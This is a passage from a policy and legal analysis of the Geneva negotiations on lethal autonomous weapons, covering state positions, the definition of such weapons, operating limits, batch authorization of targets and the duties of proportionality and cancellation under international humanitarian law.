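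The requirement applies to the weapon's design and testing, and it sets no maximum area or duration. If a commander wants a munition to search 600 square kilometres for six hours, one that reliably does so meets the requirement, while one that leaves that area or keeps attacking in the seventh hour fails it. The directive therefore requires weapons to stay within whatever limits people choose, but leaves it to the law of war and the commander's judgement to determine whether six hours is too long.

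The US directive is stricter than the expert group's December 2025 draft in one respect. It requires a weapon that cannot finish an engagement within the intended time and area to stop or get operator input before continuing, whereas the draft did not connect a weapon's shutdown mechanism with its permitted duration.

The directive also helps explain the American wording in Geneva. It requires designs that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and does not make human control the general standard. As Sari notes, it defines an operator as a person, so software cannot supply the operator's assessment.

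The United States already has a rule on time and area, but accepting an international version would still be a new commitment, because a government can revise its own directive whenever it likes. In June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum that ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, and by late September the government had not published one, according to Tan. If the update removed the time and area clause, other states could not object that the United States had broken a promise to them, because it has made them no such promise.

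The 2023 text at least shows that a major military power, the United States, considered the requirement workable. Engineers can build weapons that stop or request operator input when they reach an intended limit, and the Pentagon was willing to require this of its suppliers. Opponents of a similar international rule would have to rely on objections other than feasibility, such as the loss of flexibility or distrust of their rivals.

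### Whether people may be targets

Neither state draft would completely ban autonomous attacks on people. The draft articles forbid weapons designed to target civilians and repeat the rule that attackers may aim at "combatants and other military objectives". Soldiers remain lawful targets for an autonomous weapon if it is reliable enough and the attack follows the other rules.

Draft Protocol VI's list of unlawful systems includes those that cannot distinguish between civilians, enemy combatants and people *hors de combat*, a term that covers soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to defend themselves. A weapon that could make all these distinctions would not be unlawful on this ground.

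Suppose an army develops a drone that recognises enemy uniforms. The 2023 draft articles might allow commanders to use it against a company crossing an empty desert. The 2022 draft protocol would also require the drone to recognise a soldier who had collapsed from a wound, if the clause applies as its sponsors probably intended. That requirement might exclude almost every such weapon today, but it would exclude fewer as the software improved. The ICRC's proposal would exclude the drone permanently, because the drone's target profile represents people.

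The rolling text lacked a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons when 42 states declared it ready for negotiations in September 2025, according to the campaign group Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*. A state's signature does not show whether it wanted to add the ban later or was content without it.

The American directive treats people differently from equipment without prohibiting attacks on either. New autonomous weapons normally need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. The 2023 version exempts some weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles under an operator's supervision, but only those that attack equipment. A supervised sentry gun that fired at people would still need approval. This suggests that the Pentagon saw greater risks in targeting people, though it did not go as far as the ICRC, which called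 for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

A state's interest in this ban depends partly on the wars it expects to fight. A navy that buys autonomous guns to stop missiles could accept the ban and lose little. An army that expects mass infantry attacks under heavy jamming would lose an option it might consider essential. But its own soldiers would be safer if the enemy gave up the same weapons, so its position would depend largely on whether it trusted the enemy to comply.

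### Whether the limits should bind

Brazil has led the push for negotiations. It spoke for 39 parties and three observer states in its *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025). At the Review Conference, it belonged to a group with Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama that wanted to negotiate a binding treaty within one year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report.

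Austria regretted the late deletions but still wanted negotiations on the basis of the September elements, arguing that another mandate for discussion would not resolve the remaining disputes. That makes sense if states can strengthen a weak draft during negotiations, but those that weakened it in September would have the same veto at the next meeting.

Mills (2026) reported in *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028* that Israel, Russia and the United States opposed a binding treaty at the Review Conference. Türkiye had already said in its September statement that the group's work should be neither a step towards a legally binding instrument nor the basis of one. It preferred a framework that recorded where states agreed.

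The positions of China and the United Kingdom are less definite. China told the preparatory committee that it supported the continuous development of rules within the convention and wanted "consensus-based negotiations" on a mutually acceptable mandate. Those negotiations would be about the mandate, so China had not committed to negotiating a treaty. According to the United Nations transcript, China had told the expert group on 3 September that the redraft left some of its concerns unanswered, but did not name them in public.

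The United Kingdom wanted a new mandate that built on the September report and could win broad support. It did not join the 42 states in 2025, although it has often described the convention as the right place for these talks. As a sponsor of the 2023 draft articles, it supports a detailed account of how existing law applies, but it did not commit in its September statement to making that account binding.

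Many governments that want new rules also want the major military powers to accept them. Japan and South Korea made this point in September. South Africa wanted a clear mandate to negotiate but warned against moving the talks elsewhere, because talks without the main military powers might produce rules that the most capable armed forces would ignore. A treaty without those powers would still bind its members and might influence what other states buy, but it could not assure a Polish or South Korean commander that the weapons across the border were subject to the same limits.

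Switzerland wanted a legally binding instrument within the convention, but was open to a compromise that combined binding and politically binding elements. This combination could work well for operating limits. The treaty would require states to set a duration and an area, and non-binding guidance would cover the figures, so states could revise them without amending the treaty.

### What the counts of supporters measure

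The number of states in favour of a treaty has grown, but the published counts do not all measure the same thing. Stop Killer Robots' *Will states take the next step in 2026?* counted 46 states that considered the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations as of 12 November 2025. Angola, Hungary, Mozambique and Nigeria had joined the original 42. Varella reported that the number rose from over 40 to over 70 during the session of 2–6 March 2026, partly because a group of African states joined.

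In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate, including 66 parties to the convention. In early September, Human Rights Watch counted 76, including 70 parties. Those 70 parties are about 55% of the convention's 128, a majority but far from consensus.

Halfway through the Review Conference, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The earlier figures count states ready to negotiate on the basis of a particular text. The rise from 76 to 98 therefore does not mean that 22 more states endorsed the elements, since a state may want a treaty but dislike the draft.

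A larger group of 156 states backed a text on autonomous weapons in the UN General Assembly in 2025. It urged the parties to the convention to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiation" (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). The text did not itself start negotiations, so governments that only wanted the talks to continue could vote for it.

None of these figures measures support for a particular operating limit. Nine states evidently wanted a treaty before they endorsed such limits. They were among the eleven sponsors of the 2022 draft protocol, which had no limits on time or area. They later joined Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland's *Working paper* (2025), which called for negotiations on a text that included such limits. Of the eleven, only Argentina and the Philippines are not listed in the paper.

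The 2023 draft articles named limits on target types, duration, area and scale as possible measures. By 2025 the articles had eleven sponsors, after Czechia, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland joined the original six, according to Reaching Critical Will. None of the eleven was among the 42 states for which Brazil spoke that September. Counting only supporters of negotiations would leave these sponsors out, although they accept that such limits can be useful.

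The difference between supporting a binding protocol and supporting a particular limit would matter once drafting began. A government could support the protocol but oppose a rule restricting targets to objects that are military by nature, because its army wants to attack bridges. Another could oppose the protocol but still order its air force to limit every search to two hours. To count supporters of a limit, researchers would need each government's answer to a concrete question, such as whether an autonomous weapon may attack an ammunition lorry that nobody had identified before launch.

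## Whether limits make batch authorization acceptable

Paragraph 25 of the expert group's September 2026 report sets out which weapons the group's rules cover. The adopted text, which EJIL:Talk! quotes, describes such a weapon as a "combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". It must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with "loss of life" as the result and "without intervention by a human being operating the system". A drone that finds an ammunition lorry by itself fits this description. It is less clear whether the drone still fits when an officer has approved that lorry as one of many targets.

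Sub-paragraph (a) deals with that question in two sentences. Under the first, a weapon still fits the description even if people have specified a set of potential targets or their characteristics. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS contained only a sentence of this kind. The second, added later, excludes a weapon when the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or "specific group of targets". The chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained on 4 September that these people must "have themselves determined" the group and not merely described a class from which the system chooses, according to the automatic United Nations transcript.

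### Why the word order matters

Four days earlier, on 31 August, the ICRC had suggested "group of specific targets" instead, and several delegations, including Panama and Colombia, had supported the change, according to the United Nations (2026) transcript of the debate. In the fullest explanation, Bangladesh said that the chair's wording might let people settle only on a broad category and leave the system to pick out the targets in it, whereas the ICRC's wording makes clear that a human has determined each one.

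In den Bosch replied that he had chosen his word order deliberately. The other order would treat every component of the group as an individual target, making the word "group" superfluous, because the text could refer to the "specific target or targets" instead. Mexico and Pakistan thought the text should use that phrase, and Austria preferred their wording to the chair's.

The two wordings differ in effect when a group changes. An officer identifies an enemy tank company on a road and sends a weapon to destroy it. Before the weapon arrives, an ambulance and two civilian cars join the column. Under the chair's wording, the officer has determined a specific group, so the weapon falls outside the description, even though its software must now distinguish the company's vehicles from the others. Under the ICRC's wording, the officer would have had to determine each tank, and the ambulance and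 cars would plainly not be among them. The chair's wording is closer to American usage. Sari quotes the Pentagon's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, which covers weapons intended to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

A second group of proposals concerned time. Ireland, supporting a suggestion by Brazil, called the exception a loophole because the operator's assessment of a target or group "degrades over time" as the system operates. In den Bosch offered to add that the personnel must also determine "the moment of engagement", with weapons in mind that lie dormant long after someone has set their targets. Singapore objected that nobody who fires a missile or torpedo at a moving target can state the exact moment it will hit, and the United Kingdom proposed "circumstances of engagement" instead. In den Bosch's explanation on 4 September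 covered the "specific group of targets" but neither of these additions, so it is unclear from his explanation whether either survived.

Singapore also said that the draft already dealt with time in a later paragraph on geographical scope, duration, scale and types of target. This confirms that the operating limits were still in the text on 31 August, but it does not answer Ireland's point. The limits apply to lethal autonomous weapon systems, so if the exception excludes a dormant weapon from the description of those systems, the limits do not cover it either.

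### A list of 80 targets

In a hypothetical case, software searches drone video, intercepted calls and vehicle movements, and nominates 80 buildings and vehicles as enemy positions. An officer looks at a map with 80 markers, asks about two of them, and approves the whole list in one step. Over the next three days, guided bombs hit the 80 sets of coordinates.

On a formal reading, the personnel determined the group, because nothing would have happened without the officer's approval and the officer could have printed out the 80 targets before giving it. The chair's explanation suggests a stricter reading, because the personnel had identified the formation in his example, whereas here the software identified the group. The stricter reading is better, since the word "themselves" would add nothing if a signature were always enough. Under this reading, personnel determine the group if they have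 the evidence, time and authority to remove a target from the list, and actually consider whether to do so. They do not have to find every target without software.

The ICRC's word order would not solve the problem with this list, which is who defined it. Moving "specific" changes how narrowly someone has to define the group of targets, and eighty sets of coordinates are already about as specific as targets can be.

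The list could also fall outside the rules because the bombs fly to coordinates without selecting targets, and the software only recommends them. SIPRI noted that an earlier rolling text would not cover software that supports targeting decisions, such as the software Israel has reportedly used in Gaza. Australia said on 31 August that the text was not meant to cover systems that only supply information to an autonomous weapon. The adopted wording is looser, and a lawyer could argue that the software and the bombs are components "operating together". But the officer's approval would then count as human intervention. If it did not, an army could still rely on the exception for a group that its personnel had determined.

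Under this exception, the rules written for autonomous weapons cover a radar-seeking munition that searches an empty desert for half an hour, but not the software that in effect chose 80 targets in populated places. Rules on testing its recognition or resisting automation bias would therefore not apply to that software. France correctly pointed out in the same debate that a system outside the description is still subject to IHL, so the exception leaves no legal void. IHL requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify each of the 80 targets. But under that general duty, investigators have to reconstruct afterwards what was feasible, whereas the special rules are supposed to establish some of it in advance.

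A single approval can be a weak check. If the software is right about 95% of its nominations, four of the 80 targets are wrong, and an officer who checks ten files at random has a 58% chance of missing all four. Checking all 80 files at 15 minutes each would take one officer 20 hours, or four officers five hours. Since the strikes are spread over three days, the army could hardly claim that it had no time to do this.

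Drafters could close much of this gap by tightening the exception so that a list counts as the personnel's own only if a named person assessed each target, recorded the evidence and its age, and was free to remove the target. NATO's procedure for validating targets would probably meet this standard. The reference to circumstances would also help, because what is near a target can change between approval and attack.

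### The argument for authorising a class

Armed forces have already given something close to class authorizations against people. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes an attack about two years earlier near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine, in which a swarm of ten drones killed at least two soldiers in a field. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI identified the targets: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead" in the selected area. On that description, the area was the only limit on whom the drones killed, and it would not have protected a wounded soldier inside it or a medic who had come to fetch one.

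A more careful defence of class authorization rests on four premises:

1. Every object in the class is a lawful target.
2. The facts on which the order relies hold for the whole period.
3. The commander has judged the expected civilian harm for the whole area.
4. Someone can still stop the operation.

If all four are true, approving each target separately would protect nobody, because looking at a target protects people only when it might reveal a reason not to fire. Individual approval would only slow the attack and make the weapon depend on a radio link that the enemy can jam. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* supports part of this case. It accepts that distinction restricts when, where and under what limitations armed forces may use autonomous weapons, but denies that the principle can support a blanket ban.

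#### Is every object in the class a lawful target?

Nobody can inspect the members of a class in advance, which is a problem for this premise. Sari argues that the duty to verify a target applies to the actual person or object the weapon selects, so an operator who leaves that selection to the weapon cannot complete the duty at activation. By Sari's account, the ICRC holds that the operator must complete it before launch. Together, these views imply that no class authorization is ever lawful, even one for a ship's gun. Sari avoids this conclusion by treating the duty as continuing after activation, with the weapon carrying out some of the factual steps.

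Defenders of batch authorization can reply that, for some target classes, fitting the class description comes close to establishing that a target is lawful. An object flying at a frigate at missile speed, with a missile's radar signature, is a lawful target because of those features. The remaining risk is misidentification, but the law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, not to be certain. This reply works for incoming missiles and reasonably well for purely military radars, which are military objectives by nature. It fails for lorries, because nothing a sensor measures about a lorry makes it a lawful target.

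#### Do the facts hold for the whole period?

Ireland's point about assessments that degrade applies more strongly to a class of targets than to a list, because a commander who authorizes a class starts with less information. Sari notes that SIPRI researchers in 2021 treated it as an open question how long an assessment made before activation stays valid. The enemy also reacts. Once the first radar explodes, the crews of the others are likely to switch them off and drive to cover, perhaps in a village, so the attack itself changes the facts on which the order relied.

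A defender can answer that the permission need not run until a fixed time. It could be suspended after the first strike, or when a radar that the weapon has been tracking starts to move, until a person has looked again. This is a good answer where the commander can name the important events in advance and the weapon can detect them, which is true of a moving radar but usually not of a family returning to a farmhouse. A defender can add that target lists also go out of date, so a class authorization based on reconnaissance from twenty minutes ago may rest on better facts than a list that staff validated last week.

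#### Has the commander judged the harm for the whole area?

Proportionality applies only to attacks on military objectives, so Sari reasons that an operator has to verify targets before assessing it. An operator who cannot finish verifying targets at activation cannot finish assessing proportionality then either.

The reply is that a commander can judge in advance that striking a radar would be proportionate wherever in the area it turned out to be. That is a real judgement about proportionality, but it has to rest on the worst case, not the average. Suppose an area contains 600 places where a radar could stand. The commander expects a strike to cause 0.01 civilian deaths at 599 of them and 12 at the last, which is beside a clinic. The average is only 0.03, which conceals the danger at the clinic. The commander should instead compare the highest expected number of deaths with the advantage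 of destroying the least valuable target that the order permits, because nothing in the order prevents that target from being beside the clinic.

In the desert, excluding one place from the area lowers the highest value from 12 to 0.01. In a town, excluding every place like the clinic would leave the weapon almost nowhere to search. Commanders may therefore use class authorizations only where the premise holds, which they can check beforehand.

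#### Can someone still stop the operation?

Jamming may cut the link to the weapon, or the strike may come too fast for a person to react. If either is likely, the defence of batch authorization rests on only the first three premises, and a mistake in any of them will go uncorrected. The defender replies that people can build the stop into the weapon beforehand. Whether that is enough depends on what the law requires after activation, which depends partly on how many attacks the operation contains.

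### One attack or many

Six radars guard a stretch of coast, and aircraft can pass once any four are destroyed. Destroying only one achieves little because its neighbours cover the gap. If a lawyer assesses each strike as a separate attack, even a small expected loss of civilian life might be excessive. The military advantage is greater if all six strikes count as one attack, because together they let aircraft pass.

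Treaty practice gives the broader view some support. Germany, the United Kingdom and several other states declared when they ratified Additional Protocol I that they would assess military advantage from "the attack considered as a whole". The International Criminal Court's statute refers to "overall" military advantage when it defines the war crime of a disproportionate attack. Even the ICRC, which counts each engagement separately, lets an attacker weigh each one in light of a wider attack, so the two sides are closer on military advantage than their dispute over counting attacks suggests.

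They differ more on harm. Suppose the expected civilian deaths at the six radars are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 9. The first four strikes would be enough to open the coast, so the last two add all ten deaths and almost no advantage. A commander who assessed all six strikes together might still call them proportionate, because ten deaths would be weighed against an open coast. A fair assessment has to consider what each strike adds to the harm and to the plan, however lawyers count the attacks. For the same reason, calling an operation a single attack does not avoid the rule against treating a whole town as one military objective.

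Someone working from a list can apply that test by crossing off the two dangerous radars. Under a class authorization, nobody knows which four radars the munitions will find first, so the commander can protect the people near the two dangerous ones only by excluding those places from the area. That requires knowing about those places beforehand.

A class authorization also makes the advantage of the attack as a whole less certain. If each of six munitions has a 70% chance of destroying a different radar, and the chances are independent, the probability of destroying at least four is 74%. At 50% each, it falls to 34%. A commander who justifies every strike by the advantage of opening the coast should discount that advantage accordingly, because the munitions may well destroy two radars and kill the people beside them without opening the coast.

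If it becomes apparent halfway through an operation that the fifth of six strikes would kill nine civilians, the law requires someone to cancel or suspend "an attack". If all six strikes count as one attack, that could mean halting the whole operation, which those who prefer to count this way may not want. An armed force can hardly treat the strikes as one attack when it adds up the military advantage, then as six when it decides how much to call off. It is more sensible to consider the wider plan when valuing each strike, and to judge the harm and the duty to stop strike by strike.

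### The duty to cancel or suspend

Under Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that the objective is not a military one, that it has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. The Protocol assigns the precautions required before an attack to "those who plan or decide upon" it, but doesn't specify who must cancel or suspend one. Lawyers commonly read that duty as binding anyone in a position to stop the attack, such as a pilot or a gunner. The ICRC's study of customary law includes the word "feasible" in its version of the rule, while the treaty does not, so states outside the Protocol may face a somewhat softer duty.

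For a weapon that is already searching, people can meet the duty in several ways. A supervisor can watch its camera feed and call off the dive. A headquarters that learns of a ceasefire can recall the weapon, even if nobody is watching the feed. Engineers can also program the weapon to abort by itself under certain conditions. The Harpy, for example, aborts when a radar goes silent, but it responds only to the lost signal. If a bus stops next to a radar that keeps transmitting, the Harpy will complete its dive.

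A person can still make the legal judgement when a weapon follows a programmed condition. They can decide beforehand that no strike should go ahead if anything the size of a bus is within 50 metres, and the software only measures the size and the distance. Such a crude condition will spare some radars that the commander could lawfully have destroyed, and the enemy may start parking buses beside the others to protect them. Using civilians as shields is unlawful, but the attacker must still weigh their deaths.

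The phrase "becomes apparent" leaves unclear who must notice. An armed force could argue that nothing becomes apparent when nobody is watching, so a munition without a data link can never breach the rule. That reading would reward the force for choosing not to watch. The duty to take feasible precautions when choosing a weapon partly blocks this argument, since the force might have been able to choose a munition with a link. A harder case is a munition whose camera records the bus eight seconds before impact but sends the picture to no one. If only a person can find something apparent, the force has not breached Article 57(2)(b). Where testing has shown that a weapon can recognise something that ought to stop an attack, requiring its designers to make it stop would be more faithful to the rule's purpose.

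The negotiators seem to have overlooked how few strikes a supervisor can check at once. Suppose a munition shows its target to a supervisor for 20 seconds before impact, and the supervisor needs 15 seconds to understand the picture and send a command. The supervisor can manage one munition at a time, but if six dive together, five will strike unexamined. The order may still satisfy every operating limit, including a cap of six engagements, because none of those limits controls the pace of the strikes. An order could add that no munition may begin its dive until the supervisor has dealt with the previous one. That would slow the attack and give the radar crews some warning, but the supervisor would have time to cancel any of the six strikes.

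### Four cases

The four premises fare very differently depending on what the weapon is hunting and where.

| | Missiles approaching a ship | Radars in a desert | Vehicles in a town | Named persons on a list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every target is lawful | Yes, unless the gun mistakes an aircraft for a missile | Yes, for purely military types of radar | No | Only while each person may lawfully be attacked |
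| The facts hold | Until the missile arrives | While the reconnaissance is fresh | For a minute or so | Perhaps not even for a minute |
| Harm judged for the whole area | Usually, in open water | Yes, if the desert is empty | No | Rarely, because the people move |
| Someone can stop it | The gun, yes; a single burst, rarely | With a data link | Seldom in time | Only while someone is watching |

#### Missiles approaching a ship

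The most important limits here are the type of target and the condition that the object must be heading for the ship. A cap on engagements could get the crew killed, a time limit adds little, and a limit on area matters mainly near airports and in crowded straits. If those places are excluded, a class authorization is justified, and requiring individual approval would often mean losing the ship.

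Czechia worried on 31 August that the description might automatically cover missile defences and similar systems that have to react within seconds. It probably does cover many of them. In den Bosch said on 4 September that the description depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose, and a gun that can shoot down a missile can usually shoot down a crewed aircraft. He had earlier rejected a Chinese proposal to cover only systems designed primarily to kill people, citing the 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun, which proved very effective against tanks. But the rules would not necessarily ban the systems they cover. A navy that already restricts its guns to fast incoming objects has little to fear from a rule requiring it to limit the type of target.

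#### Radars in a desert

The limit on area reduces expected harm the most, because in an empty desert that harm is low wherever the weapon strikes. The limit on target type is the next most important, and it has to exclude any type of radar that civilian airports also use. The time limit keeps the first two reliable, since a mobile radar can leave the desert and a convoy of refugees can enter it. A cap on engagements limits the harm if the library of target signatures contains an error.

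This is the best case for class authorization on land. Its most serious remaining weakness is the lack of a way to stop the attack. If the munitions have no data link, the commander should allow a much shorter search and have a reason for not using munitions that have one.

#### Vehicles in a town

No combination of the operating limits makes batch authorization acceptable in a town where people still live. A narrower target type would reduce the number of civilian vehicles that the weapon mistakes for its target, but it would not protect bystanders near a correctly identified one. Limiting the area to a single street would still endanger the people in that street. If the time limit were short enough for the last observation of the area to remain valid, the weapon would have no time to search. A cap would only limit the total damage.

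A commander could instead let the weapon search and have a person approve each strike. That may work if the person has time to examine each target, but it replaces the class authorization with a series of individual decisions. If the communications link fails during the search, the weapon should not revert to the class authorization.

#### Named persons on a list

A list of twelve enemy commanders seems like the opposite of a class authorization. The permitted type of target is about as narrow as it can be, since the staff know every name and a drone with face recognition only has to find the people listed.

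The drone may still mistake strangers for the commanders on its list. Suppose it sees 20,000 faces in a city and compares each with the twelve on its list, and one comparison in 100,000 produces a false match. The 240,000 comparisons will produce 2.4 false matches on average. If three of the commanders are in the city and the drone recognises all three, about 44% of its matches will be strangers. A tight geographic limit removes most of this risk. In a military compound with 50 people, the expected number of false matches drops to 0.006.

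Matching a face does not settle a person's legal status. A commander who has surrendered or is lying wounded in a hospital bed still has the same face. If some of the twelve are civilians who take part in the fighting only from time to time, even a perfect match does not show whether the law permits an attack at that moment, and none of the four limits can establish that. Someone has to look at the person and what he or she is doing shortly before the strike, and have the power to call it off.

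The wording of paragraph 25 makes this case more troubling. Because the personnel have determined the specific targets, the drone may fall outside the description of an autonomous weapon. The ICRC proposed in August to ban "LAWS" whose target profile represents one or more persons. If a drone hunting named people does not count as one, the ban would miss it, even though its profile is a human face. After the Review Conference, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on the ICRC's blog, called for states to revisit a specific prohibition on anti-personnel autonomous weapons. Drafters who take up that call would need to prohibit any weapon that finds and strikes people by matching a profile, whether or not someone chose the names beforehand.
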